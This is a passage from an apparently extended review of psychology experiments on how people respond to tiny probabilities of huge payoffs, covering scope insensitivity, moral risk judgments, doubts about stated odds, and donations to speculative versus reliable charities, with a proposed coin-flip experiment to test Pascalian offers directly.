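People may also have sensible reasons for giving flat answers. They may doubt that a large programme will deliver what it promises, or assume that a small one will do more than promised. For example, someone who pays to protect a habitat for the sake of two endangered species may expect the other three that live there to survive as well. Doubt about delivery would be much stronger with a Pascalian offer, because its promise is far harder to believe than a promise to put a net over a pond.

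But the surveys that Carson defends are less relevant here. They test whether people will pay more for more, and he stresses that economic theory doesn't specify how much more. An offer 2.8 times as high for ten times as much land passes the test. A Pascalian offer depends on the value people place on the payoff growing fast enough to make up for the tiny odds, so people may still refuse if they value a larger payoff more, but not by enough.

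People respond much more to the size of what is at stake when they can compare different amounts. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird survey, pointed out in a 2010 foreword to Desvousges and colleagues' report that shoppers normally see alternatives side by side, whereas these respondents saw only one number. Later surveys that let people choose between different amounts found more sensitivity, although they may also overstate what people would really pay by a larger margin. In the last part of their third experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues listed three treatments together. One would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the last 20,000 of 290,000. Most students now ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% by proportion.

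Long-Shot Utopia already presents its two numbers side by side, so any donor will notice that 10²⁷ is more than 1,000. It is less clear whether donors will grasp how much more. The numbers compared in these experiments differed by a factor of two, not 10²⁴.

### Multiplying the payoff by a million

Suppose the research in Long-Shot Utopia could produce 10³³ lives instead of 10²⁷, still with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success. The expected value rises from a billion lives to a million billion. How much more the research appeals to the donor depends on how the donor's reaction grows with the number of lives.

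One estimate comes from an experiment on wars that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe. Participants' sense of how large a death toll was grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. If a donor values lives in this way, a payoff a million times as large feels 83 times as large. The two options score as follows:

Research, 10²⁷ lives: 10⁻¹⁸ × (10²⁷)^0.32 = 10^−9.4

Research, 10³³ lives: 10⁻¹⁸ × (10³³)^0.32 = 10^−7.4

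Charity: 1,000^0.32 = 10^0.96

The donor refuses both times by an enormous margin. The table shows the same calculation for other responses, assuming the donor believes the odds and weighs them correctly.

| How the donor's response grows | Effect of a payoff a million times as large | Payoff needed to beat a sure 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | 1,000,000 times as attractive | 10²¹ lives |
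| As deaths in wars (power of 0.32) | 83 times | about 10⁵⁹ lives |
| As the average offers for birds | 1.33 times | about 10⁸⁷³ lives |
| As the logarithm of the number | 1.22 times | 1 followed by three billion billion zeros |
| Flat | No change | No payoff is enough |

The figure for birds assumes that each hundredfold increase raises the response by 10%, as it did in the survey. A millionfold increase is three of those steps, so it raises the response by about 33% (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). The survey went no higher than 200,000 birds, so this is a very long extrapolation, and none of the exponents is a reliable forecast. The pattern is more robust. For every response except the flat one, some payoff would be enough, so the donors with those responses are all fanatics in the technical sense, and Yudkowsky's mugger can easily name a number larger than any in the table. In practice it would be very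 hard to tell the donor with the logarithmic response from the one who doesn't respond at all.

Insensitivity also makes longer shots look worse even when their expected value is the same. Suppose the payoff grows by a factor of a million while the chance of success shrinks by the same factor. A donor who responds in proportion finds both offers equally attractive, but the donor with the exponent of 0.32 finds the new one about 12,000 times less attractive.

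Overweighting the small probability, by contrast, makes a donor more willing to take the gamble. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weights, the donor with the 0.32 exponent would accept once the payoff reached about 2 × 10³⁷ lives, so multiplying the original 10²⁷ by a million twice would be enough. If that donor neglected the odds and reacted as if the chance were 1 in 100, they would accept the original payoff. The donor with the logarithmic response would still refuse, because a hundredth of 27, the logarithm of 10²⁷, is less than 3, the logarithm of 1,000.

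All of this depends on how the fundraiser presents the numbers. In the experiment on wars, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional, when participants read the number of deaths per day instead of per war. So a donor's curve isn't a fixed trait, and describing the same 10²⁷ lives differently could change the answer.

### Seeing the number and setting it aside

People can respond the same way to very different stakes either because they don't grasp the difference between 10²⁷ and 10³³ or because they grasp it but think it shouldn't settle the matter. Barrett, who counts every extra happy life in full and still rejects fanaticism, belongs to the second group.

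Both kinds of people seem to have taken part in the first refugee experiment. Nearly all the students reported that the two water programmes would save the same number of lives. When the experimenters then asked where it was better to save them, 44% chose the smaller camp. These students had noticed the number and apparently thought that something else mattered too. Another 42% said it made no difference, but they had tended to rate the smaller camp higher when the camps appeared on separate pages, a result that just missed statistical significance. These ratings conflicted with their stated view, and they would presumably have corrected them if someone had pointed out the conflict.

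Some people don't know how much charities differ in effectiveness. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, Caviola (2020) found that laypeople thought the best charities for the global poor were 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts estimated 100 times. The study also found that learning of this gap changed how people gave.

Judgments about human extinction depend heavily on what people count. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. As Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk*, Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only extinction also rules out everyone who would have lived later.

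In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to make a similar comparison, in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of humanity. People agreed that extinction needs to be prevented, but most answered as Parfit predicted. In the plain version of the question, fewer than a quarter thought going from 80% to 100% was the greater loss.

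Most participants left out the future, which isn't insensitivity to numbers in the ordinary sense. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who counts only the people alive today, and counts them correctly, will give the majority's answer. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to roughly half when the question was about an animal species, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. It rose to about three-quarters when survival would lead to a utopia. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering.

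A fundraiser for Long-Shot Utopia could therefore benefit somewhat from describing the good lives at stake. But the participants compared catastrophes that were certain to happen, which is much easier than weighing a remote chance of one.

Matthew Coleman and colleagues asked about probability in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), a series of studies in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. People wanted society to spend much more on preventing it, but thought the chance would need to be about 30% before prevention deserved to be the highest priority. Arguments for ranking it higher did little to change their minds.

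With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Some participants may never have done that multiplication, while others may have done it and still put poverty or war first, perhaps because they doubted that more money would reduce the risk. A rating of priorities can't separate these groups. Researchers could separate them better by asking people to work out the expected deaths and then letting them revise their answers.

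## Experiments on moral choices between sure and risky outcomes

In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people to choose between saving some lives for certain and taking a chance on saving more. The surveys about birds, refugees and extinction didn't include this choice. Yeo's odds were still far better than those in a Pascalian offer.

### A sure 45 lives or a 90% chance of 50

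Participants imagined captaining a ship in a storm and finding 50 people on an island. A sure rescue would save 45 of them, picked by lottery. A riskier rescue had a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Other participants read a version with worse odds, in which they chose between saving 5 people for certain and a 10% chance of saving all 50. In both versions, the two rescues saved the same number of people on average.

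Participants said whether the captain must choose the sure rescue, must choose the risky one, or may choose either. Yeo calls these judgments moral risk preferences, and each has some support in philosophy. Lara Buchak argues for caution when we don't know how the people affected feel about risk. Frances Kamm's work suggests that solidarity may oblige the captain to give everyone a good chance of survival instead of saving only some. Someone who judges by the expected number of lives saved should allow either rescue.

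Many earlier studies asked people which option they would prefer, but people can prefer something they think is wrong. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, participants chose the utilitarian option 51% of the time but judged it acceptable only 43% of the time. Other studies asked whether someone "should" take the risk, and a yes could mean either that the person must take it or just that they may.

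Yeo recruited 400 people online and paid them 50 cents each. Half judged the rescue, and the other half judged a factory accident in which a bystander could spread toxic gas over 50 people or concentrate it on a few. About half of the recruits failed an attention check, leaving 201 usable responses, 98 for the rescue and 103 for the gas. In both cases, the least popular answer was that the sure option is obligatory. About a quarter gave that answer in the gas case. For the rescue, the test statistic Yeo gives fits only one split of the 98 answers, in which 22 people said the captain must choose the sure rescue and the other two answers got 36 and 40.

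Neither split differed significantly from an even three-way division (p = 0.065 and p = 0.081), which is what random clicking would produce. Half the recruits failed an attention check, so some of those who passed were probably guessing too, which makes the exact percentages unreliable.

In a further study, 189 of another 400 recruits gave usable responses to questions about risks to a single person. In one case, a bystander could give a poisoned stranger an antidote that was certain to add nine years of life, or one with a 90% chance of adding ten. The answers split about evenly. In the other case, toxic gas threatened one office worker, and about half of the participants said that either option was permissible. Guessing would very rarely produce that result (p = 0.001). Yeo also suggests that caution is more popular when the benefit goes to one person than when it goes to many. But Yeo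 bases this on comparing the p-values of separate tests, which doesn't show that the two groups differed.

These results count against the idea that people refuse Pascalian offers because they have a strong moral aversion to gambling with lives at any odds. A donor who squares probabilities, or takes the square root of the number of lives, would prefer the sure rescue in both versions. If most people felt such an aversion, more than about a quarter should have said that the captain must play safe, though some who allowed either rescue may still have preferred the sure one. People do seem more careful with lives than with money. *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* found that participants were 14 to 22 percentage points more likely to accept a gamble when it involved money.

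### What 98 answers can and can't rule out

People tend to value small chances of winning money above their expected value and large chances below it. In an experiment that Yeo cites, people would pay only $63 on average for a 90% chance of $100. If people treat lives as they treat dollars, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas predict a similar switch in the rescue case. Saving 45 people for sure scores 28, while a 90% chance of saving 50 scores 22. But a 10% chance of saving 50 scores 5.8, while saving 5 for sure scores 4.1.

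Yeo found no sign of this switch. The answers at 10% and 90% did not differ significantly in the rescue case (p = 0.63), the gas case (p = 0.47) or either of the single-person cases.

Only about 49 people judged each version of the rescue, which is too few to rule out a switch from "must choose the sure rescue" to "must take the risk" as the odds get worse. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting this switch only if about 25 in every 100 people changed their answer, for example if support for the sure rescue fell from 46% to 20%. If ten in every 100 had changed, the test would have missed it more than four times out of five. Yeo's results therefore make a very large effect of probability unlikely but are compatible with a moderate one, so they are weak support for Yeo's claim that probability doesn't distort these judgments.

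### Raising a risk from 0% or up to 100%

With larger samples, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, did find that probabilities matter beyond their effect on expected value. In their first study, 1,019 people read about Harry, who in some versions could save two people from certain death by raising the risk of dying for each of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. In others, he could kill one bystander to lower the risk for each of eight people by 25 points. On average, every plan would save two lives and cost one. Participants rated whether Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

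| Where the 25-point change happens | Raising the risk to four bystanders | Lowering the risk to a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0% and 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Between 25% and 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Between 75% and 100% | −0.55 | 0.81 |

People objected more to imposing a risk when it brought the bystanders closer to certain death. The small rise in the right-hand column was not statistically significant. Prospect theory doesn't predict the pattern for harm either. It implies that people notice changes most near 0% and 100%, so the plan that put safe bystanders at risk should have been unpopular too, but it was the most popular of the four.

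People seem to judge such plans by the risk the bystanders end up with. In another study, participants rated a plan that raised the risk from 0% to 50% about the same as one that raised it from 25% to 50%, although the first causes twice as many expected deaths. The 71% of participants who correctly recalled both numbers answered in much the same way, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the result.

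Seeing the plans side by side made people depart further from expected value. One plan raised the risk to four bystanders from 0% to 95%, adding 3.8 expected deaths to save two people. Another raised it from 95% to 100%, adding 0.2 expected deaths. People who saw only one plan rejected the first (−1.85) and accepted the second (0.75), but people asked to choose between the two plans showed no significant preference. In the earlier experiment on medical treatments, by contrast, comparing options made people pay more attention to the number of lives saved.

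The results were similar when the choice was about saving people. Harry could help a group of eight in two ways, each of which meant killing a bystander. One plan cut the group's risk of death from 25% to 0%, saving two lives in expectation, and the other cut it from 100% to 25%, saving six. People who saw only one plan rated the larger cut higher, but those who compared the two had no significant preference. Only 84 people made this comparison.

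Ryazanov and colleagues also ran a version about investments. Participants gave about the same rating to raising the risk of losing $10,000 from 5% to 50% as to raising it from 50% to 95%, but they gave clearly different ratings to the same two changes in the risk of ten deaths. Prospect theory's standard formulas come from choices about money, so this difference is a reason to be careful when applying them to lives, even when the odds aren't extreme.

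The smallest change in probability in these studies was five percentage points, so they don't show how people respond to odds of one in a billion. If the pattern for harm continues down to tiny risks, people should find it fairly easy to expose a huge number of strangers to such a risk, because the strangers end up almost perfectly safe. That would make it easier to refuse Yudkowsky's mugger. It would do little to explain why anyone refuses to fund Long-Shot Utopia, since where the change fell on the probability scale made no detectable difference when people judged benefits.

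### Killing one person for a 1% chance of saving 500

The same group later tested smaller chances of saving people in *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper was mainly about threshold deontology, the view that killing is wrong unless it does enough good. Of the 110 people in the first study, 27% supported killing 99 people to save 100, 48% supported killing one to save two, and 80% supported killing one to save 100. About 80% also supported taking a 2% chance of killing one person to save two. This has the same ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost as killing one to save 100.

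People responded to the ratio of people saved to people killed, not to the number of extra survivors. In a story about a man who can intercept a missile, 80% supported killing one person to save two, 80% supported killing 10 to save 20, and 77% supported killing 100 to save 200. Each version had only about 43 participants, so the study could have missed a small difference.

Changing the probability of the harm also made no detectable difference in a sample of 616 people. For example, 92% supported taking a 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five, and 86% supported killing one person for certain to save five. People's judgments about harm therefore stayed close to expected value even at a probability of 1%.

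They did not do so when the benefit was uncertain. In the final study, 603 people considered a scenario in which a missile might hit a group of people. Bob could fire a rocket that would certainly destroy the missile but would also kill one or four people in a field. The group was larger when the missile was less likely to hit it, so the expected number of lives saved stayed the same.

| Chance that the missile would hit the group | Largest group | Share who thought Bob should fire |
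|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 84% |
| 50% | 10 | 68% |
| 20% | 25 | 66% |
| 10% | 50 | 60% |
| 1% | 500 | 40% |

This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to a Pascalian offer, and support fell by more than half. (It also shows how easily Yeo's study could have missed an effect, since support fell by only about eight points between 50% and 10%.)

The killing may account for much of the decline. At odds of 1 in 100, the death of the person in the field will almost certainly save no one. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people recognise a stronger duty not to kill than to save, and that they are free to prefer a certain rescue when they do help. A donor who funds Long-Shot Utopia doesn't kill anybody, although the 1,000 people who would otherwise have been saved go without help.

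Ryazanov and colleagues also call the result consistent with prospect theory, which holds that people dislike risk when they stand to gain. But the theory has an exception for small chances, because people overweight them. Under its 1992 formulas, a 1% chance of saving 500 lives has a value of about 13, compared with about 4 for saving five for certain, so support should have risen at 1% rather than fallen.

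Rounding to zero could explain some of the refusals. It can't describe the 40% who still wanted Bob to fire, because killing someone to stop a missile that poses no danger would be pointless. Scope insensitivity could also explain the refusals. If people's sense of a number grows as slowly as it did in the experiment on deaths in wars, a 1% chance of saving 500 people feels about 1/23 as valuable as saving five for certain. The study can't separate these explanations, because the chance fell by the same factor as the group grew. The series of charities in *Tiny probabilities of great value* has the same limitation from Charity B onward.

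### When people don't believe what the story tells them

All of these experiments assume that participants accept the stated odds. Shou and Song (2017) checked this assumption in *Decisions in moral dilemmas* by asking people how likely they thought each outcome was.

*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* reports two experiments on moral choices. In one story, a truck driver could swerve into a pedestrian to avoid pushing a car with five passengers off a cliff. In the other, a gangster threatened to shoot five hostages unless the participant pushed a bystander over a cliff. In the second experiment, with 401 people, the instructions stated outright who "will die" and who "will not die" after each choice. Participants still put the chance of the stated deaths at about 77% on average, and that of the stated survivals at about 54%. Most estimates were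 below 100%.

Participants estimated that the five car passengers had about a 74% chance of surviving if the truck swerved, but that the hostages had only about a 40% chance if James went over the cliff. Among those who had to choose between the two deadly options, about three-quarters thought it better to hit the pedestrian, and about four in ten thought it better to push James. Once Shou and Song accounted for these estimates, the difference between the stories was no longer statistically significant.

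People might have adjusted their estimates to justify a choice they had already made. To test this, Shou and Song asked some participants for estimates before they chose, and gave others a third option in which nobody died. The estimates hardly changed. But disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because almost everyone who refused to kill still gave estimates that implied killing would do more good. People also favoured utilitarian judgments less when told that outcomes "might" happen than when told that they "will", according to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*.

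The gangster resembles Yudkowsky's mugger in that each threatens to kill people unless the listener does what he wants, and the listener has only his word that he will spare them. If people doubt a gangster's word about five hostages even when the experimenters vouch for it, they will surely doubt a stranger who claims magic powers.

But doubt on this scale would make little difference to Long-Shot Utopia. Even at 40% of the stated odds, the research would save 400 million lives in expectation. Disbelief would justify choosing the charity only if the donor thought success was more than a million times less likely than stated. A donor who doubts that anyone could estimate such a chance so exactly might also think the true odds are better than one in a billion billion. Shou and Song's results show that people replace a stated certainty with their own estimate, but not what they do with a stated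 probability close to zero.

### Does anyone know that a lottery ticket has lost?

If people round a tiny chance to zero, we might expect them to say they know the event won't happen. In *Lottery judgments*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2017) asked about Harry, who has missed the announcement of a lottery's winning number. He knows the odds and correctly believes that his ticket has lost. In the survey that asked whether Harry knows that it has lost, 81% of the usable answers, from 168 people, were no.

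Longer odds did not detectably change this. When the chance of winning was 1 in 10,000, 14% said that Harry knew he had lost. In a separate group that read about a chance of 1 in 10⁸⁰, 17% said so. Most people would not say that Harry knew, even at 1 in 10⁸⁰, which is far longer odds than in Long-Shot Utopia.

People were much more willing to say that Harry was justified in believing it. The share who said this rose from 82% at 1 in 10,000 to 97% at 1 in 10⁸⁰, and people also became more confident in their answers. So people can notice that one tiny chance is smaller than another, but they don't treat any chance as small enough for Harry to know it.

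That is evidence against a literal form of rounding to zero, in which people think a very unlikely event can't happen. But it doesn't show how they would act, and rounding to zero is a claim about choices. Someone can deny that Harry knows he has lost and still advise him to throw the ticket away.

People also cared what kind of evidence Harry had. In another of the group's surveys, 96% said that his belief was justified if he had heard the winning numbers on the news, compared with 83% if he had only the odds of 1 in 14 million to go on. In the survey about knowledge, 16% said at those odds that Harry knew his ticket would lose, and 17% said so at 1 in 100 million. The share rose to 24% when the odds were 1 in 100 million because the Mafia had rigged the draw, so an explanation of why the ticket would lose made more difference than longer odds.

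The same distinction may affect how people respond to Pascalian offers. A mugger's story has an obvious explanation, that he wants their money, so many people would probably say they know he is lying. In Long-Shot Utopia, they have only a stated probability to go on. They might refuse both offers but regard the mugger's powers as impossible and the research as possible but hopeless.

### How to test Pascalian offers directly

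No published experiment appears to have put Pascal's mugging, or any other test of fanaticism, to ordinary people. Yeo warns that the rescue results may not apply to very large outcomes with probabilities such as 1 in 100,000. The lowest chance of saving anyone in the missile study was 1 in 100. The belief that most people would refuse Long-Shot Utopia may well be right, but no one has tested it directly.

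A useful experiment would vary the chance of success and the number of lives separately. Coin flips would make small chances easy to explain and hard to dispute. The chance of seven heads in a row is 1 in 128, and the chance of seventeen is 1 in 131,072. The odds in Barrett's Long-Shot Utopia are about the same as the odds of 60 heads in a row.

Suppose participants read about a locked store of vaccine that opens only if every coin flip lands heads. The vaccine would save either a million people or a billion. The alternative is a smaller supply that is certain to save some people. Neither choice involves killing anyone. Participants see a list of possible numbers of people the smaller supply would save, and give one of Yeo's three answers for each. Their answers show roughly how many lives saved for certain they consider as good as the gamble. The table shows how people would answer if each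 had only the one habit described.

| Participant | 7 heads, a million lives | 17 heads, a million lives | 7 heads, a billion lives | 17 heads, a billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by expected value | 7,800 | 8 | 7.8 million | 7,600 |
| Rounds chances below 1 in 10,000 to zero | 7,800 | 0 | 7.8 million | 0 |
| Treats every number above a million as a million | 7,800 | 8 | 7,800 | 8 |
| Reacts to any small chance as if it were 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
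| Trusts a promise less the larger it is | 3,900 | 4 | 3,900 | 4 |

The doubter in the last row thinks the vaccine has a 1 in 2 chance of saving a million people as promised, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving a billion. The doubter's answers follow the same pattern as those of the scope-insensitive person two rows above, because neither changes their answers when the promised payoff becomes a thousand times larger. Changing the odds and the payoff therefore can't distinguish disbelief from scope insensitivity.

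Researchers could improve the experiment by asking participants, as Shou and Song did, how likely they think the vaccine is to work as promised if the store opens. They could also vary the evidence for the promise, giving some participants only a stranger's word and telling others that independent inspectors have tested the vaccine and counted the doses. Better evidence should raise only the doubter's answers, especially when a billion lives are at stake.

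To detect whether people round tiny chances down to zero, a study would need to ask each participant about runs of heads of several lengths. Buffon's threshold falls between thirteen heads in a row and fourteen, so the answers of someone who follows his rule would drop from a substantial number to zero between those two lengths. A risk-averse person's answers would fall gradually. Researchers would have to examine each person's answers separately, because the average also falls gradually if people have different thresholds. Comparing options can change people's judgments, as it did in the studies about Harry, so another group should see only one version each.

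The experiment would have to be much larger than Yeo's. Researchers would need up to 390 usable responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups. If half the recruits failed an attention check again, researchers would have to recruit about 3,100 people for four groups. Participants could still give answers about an imaginary vaccine that they wouldn't back with their own money.

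## Donations to causes with a small chance of success

Unlike people judging a hypothetical rescue, donors to charities that try to prevent pandemics or nuclear war give real money, and they have to accept that their gifts may well achieve nothing.

### Bed nets or nuclear war

Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, paid 1,506 people, a representative sample of the UK population, 75 pence each to fill in three questionnaires. Each participant then saw two charities and could keep the money or give some or all of it to one of them. One was a reliable charity that treated people for parasitic worms, sent cash to the poor or handed out malaria nets. The other was a speculative charity that worked on pandemics, nuclear war or the risks of artificial intelligence. Participants knew that Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective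 giving, had recommended all six charities.

Later in the study, participants earned up to 98 pence more and saw just one of the six charities, picked at random. The results leave out 261 people who failed more than one attention or comprehension check.

| | Reliable charity | Speculative charity |
|---|---|---|
| Both on offer: share of donors who chose it | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Both on offer: average gift | 51.5p | 45.6p |
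| Shown alone: share of people who gave | 36.3% | 22.8% |
| Shown alone: average gift | 26.6p | 20.6p |

When people were offered both charities, more than five times as many donors chose the reliable one. When people were offered only one charity, the reliable ones attracted 1.6 times as many donors and raised about twice as much per person asked. The first comparison exaggerates the preference because participants could give to only one charity, so someone who slightly preferred malaria nets counted as much as someone who thought the alternative was worthless. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes also give more weight to the second result.

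Nearly a quarter of the people who saw only a speculative charity gave it some of their own money. They probably hadn't rounded its chance of success to zero, although a few may have given just to feel generous.

### How long the odds seemed

People gave even the speculative charities a moderate chance of success. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes asked another 101 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each charity's work was to succeed. The three speculative charities averaged between 4.1 and 4.3, and the reliable ones between 5.9 and 7.4. If a 4 means roughly a 40% chance, the donors faced odds close to a coin flip's, far better than the one in a billion billion chance in Long-Shot Utopia.

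The speculative charities were rated about a third less likely to succeed, and they raised about half as much per person when shown alone. Someone who went by expected value would also have counted how much these charities could achieve in their favor. There is no sign that donors did so, which fits the earlier finding that people underestimate how much charities differ in the scale of their effects.

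The charities differed in their causes as well as their odds of success. A donor may care more about children with malaria than about a war that hasn't happened, or may think that AI risk is silly. To remove such differences, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes showed a tenth of the participants descriptions without names or causes, which said little more than how likely each charity's work was to succeed. The result was inconclusive. This group had only about 125 people, and if they gave as often as everyone else, only about 45 of them chose a charity. Participants may therefore have preferred the reliable charities as much for their causes as for their odds.

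### Which people gave to the speculative charities

If people avoid long shots because they dislike gambling in general, the most cautious participants should have avoided the speculative charities most. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes measured caution with a game in which participants could open up to 25 boxes. Each box paid 2 pence, but one held a bomb that wiped out all their earnings. Opening 12 or 13 boxes gave the highest expected earnings. The researchers classed the 84% of participants who opened fewer than 13 as risk-averse.

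Participants who opened fewer boxes were no more likely than others to choose the reliable charity. Numeracy, empathy, optimism and dislike of unknown odds didn't predict the choice either. The full model, which also included age, religion, education and other background facts, had 25 predictors and accounted for 6.4% of the variation in what 307 donors chose. In a sample that size, 25 predictors made of random numbers would account for about 8% on average.

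Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes conclude that most of these traits have a negligible effect, but that is a little too strong for risk attitude. Their test rules out an effect of more than one percentage point per box. Someone who opened 13 boxes could still be almost ten points more likely to choose a speculative charity than someone who opened three, which is a large difference when only 15% of donors chose one. The numeracy result is also less informative than it looks, because almost everyone scored at least 8 out of 10.

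When participants saw a single charity, most gave less often if it was speculative. The one exception was the pure altruists, who gave about equally often to both kinds. Pure altruists care about the good a gift does and not about how giving feels, and Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes classed about 12% of participants this way based on what they recalled of their past giving. The researchers had predicted this exception, but they tested seven traits, and with seven tests there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

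Donors who chose a speculative charity tended to rate its impact higher. They gave these ratings after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choice.

The study also tested whether a lesson in expected value would change donations. About a tenth of participants read a short introduction to the idea before choosing. Another tenth read about "midontic decision theory", a nonsense theory the researchers had made up, which also advised taking risks when the possible outcome is good enough. If both texts had the same effect, participants were probably doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. But only about 45 donors read each text. With groups that small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two lessons only if the real one raised the speculative charities' share of donors from 15% to about 40%. It is still unknown whether people would fund more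 long shots if they understood expected value.

### Risk as an excuse for keeping the money

A person who turns down a risky cause may just want to keep the money. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested this with 100 Stanford students, using donations to the American Red Cross. She first found the donation that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves, which averaged about $17. For a student who said $20, one risky donation gave the Red Cross a 95% chance of getting $20 and a 5% chance of getting nothing.

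The students then chose between risky donations and various sure amounts. In some choices the sure money also went to the Red Cross, so the student had nothing to gain either way, and in others the student got it. One choice, picked at random, was carried out with real money. The table shows how much the average student valued a risky donation, as a percentage of a sure one, calculated from Exley's regression results for the 57 students in her main analysis.

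| Chance that the Red Cross gets the money | Value when the sure money goes to the Red Cross | Value when the sure money goes to the student |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 68% |
| 75% | 74% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 25% | 30% | 27% |
| 10% | 17% | 18% |
| 5% | 11% | 15% |

A 5% risk of failure lowered the value the students placed on a donation by 8% when they had nothing to gain, and by 32% when they could take the money instead. The same students faced the same risk both times, so their view of the odds can't explain the difference. They also became more tolerant of risk when it suited them, valuing a gamble for themselves more highly when the alternative was a sure donation than when it was sure money of their own. Doubts about how the Red Cross spends its money can't explain this greater tolerance.

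*A Model of Justification* (2020) explains the pattern by assuming that people want to be able to defend their choices. Many attitudes to risk are defensible, so a person can be cautious when the charity's money is at stake and bolder when their own is.

The effect is probably smaller than Exley found. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with students at the University of Pittsburgh, using a children's hospital as the charity. Having their own money at stake lowered the value that students put on risky donations by 4.7 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 in the original. The replication did not reproduce Exley's finding that participants also became more tolerant of risk to themselves.

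In both experiments, the excuse worked mainly when the donation was likely to succeed. At a 10% chance, Exley's students valued the donation about the same whoever got the sure money. At 5%, they valued it at about three times its expected value, and slightly more when their own money was at stake. Some of that excess may be noise, since a careless answer near the bottom of the scale can only be too high. Perhaps people don't need an excuse to turn down a 5% chance. Exley's experiment gives no reason to think that selfish excuses become more powerful as the chance of success shrinks.

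The main analysis leaves out the students most likely to want an excuse, the 42 who would not give up $10 even to send the Red Cross $30. When Exley included them, students valued a 5% gamble for themselves 29 percentage points more than a 5% gamble for the charity, up from 3 points. But she had to assume that $30 for the charity was worth $10 to these students, although they had all refused that trade. Part of the gap therefore comes from their ordinary preference for keeping their own money, regardless of risk.

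The odds in a Pascalian offer are usually vague as well as long. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (2020), found that people use unknown odds about as much as known odds to excuse not giving. *Morality Meets Risk*, a newer working paper, reports that people make such excuses when losses are at stake as well as gains, so the motive could also affect how they respond to offers to avert a disaster.

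Self-interest can explain a refusal only if refusing leaves the person better off. Pascal keeps his wallet if he turns down the mugger, and the British participants who saw a single speculative charity kept their pennies if they gave nothing. A donor in Long-Shot Utopia gives the money away whichever option they choose. The 84.7% of British donors who picked the reliable charity had also already decided to give some money away, so wanting to keep it can't explain why they preferred malaria nets.

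Hypothetical judgments may not predict how people act when their own money is at stake. People who judge a fictional captain's rescue lose no money whatever they answer, and neither did Exley's students when the Red Cross got the money either way. When a choice did cost the students money, many of them reacted differently to the same risk. People were also less generous than Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes expected. They had planned for about two-thirds of participants to donate, but only 36% did. Even with real money, though, people may not think carefully when the most they can lose is 75 pence.

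### A small chance of a large matching gift

Long odds can also attract donors. Fundraisers often promise that a sponsor will add a dollar for every dollar the public gives. Ahles, Lahey and Palma (2025), in *Jackpot for Good*, tested whether a small chance of a much larger match would work as well. They gave 1,402 Americans ten 50-cent tokens each to divide between themselves and a hunger charity. Participants did this for three charities, and one of the three decisions counted for real.

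| What the sponsor adds for each token given | Average gift, out of 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.46 |
| 1 token for certain | 5.16 |
| A 10% chance of 10 tokens | 4.79 |
| A 1% chance of 100 tokens | 5.11 |
| Half a token for certain | 4.54 |
| A 1% chance of 50 tokens | 4.51 |
| A 0.5% chance of 100 tokens | 4.99 |

A 1% chance of a 100-token match raised gifts almost as much as a guaranteed match. Lowering the chance to 0.5% made little difference, though it halved the match's expected value. A guaranteed half-token match, which has the same expected value as the 0.5% chance, had almost no effect. Ahles and colleagues attribute this to the overweighting of small chances. Probability neglect would produce the same pattern, since donors seem to have noticed the 100 tokens more than the odds.

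The differences are small, though. The 0.5% chance raised the average gift by about half a token (26 cents), and the increase was only marginally significant (p = 0.096). Ahles and colleagues point out that gifts in this group did not differ significantly from gifts with a guaranteed match. But the data are also compatible with an average gift 0.8 tokens lower than under the guaranteed match, which would mean the lottery had no effect.

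The two experiments put different things at risk, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the preference for reliable charities. The hunger charity always received the donor's own gift, and the lottery could only add to it. A donor who accepts a Pascalian offer gives up a sure good for a tiny chance of a much larger one. Participants also had little reason to doubt the lottery's odds, since they spun a digital wheel at the end and saw whether the charity had won, whereas nobody can check the odds of preventing a nuclear war that way.

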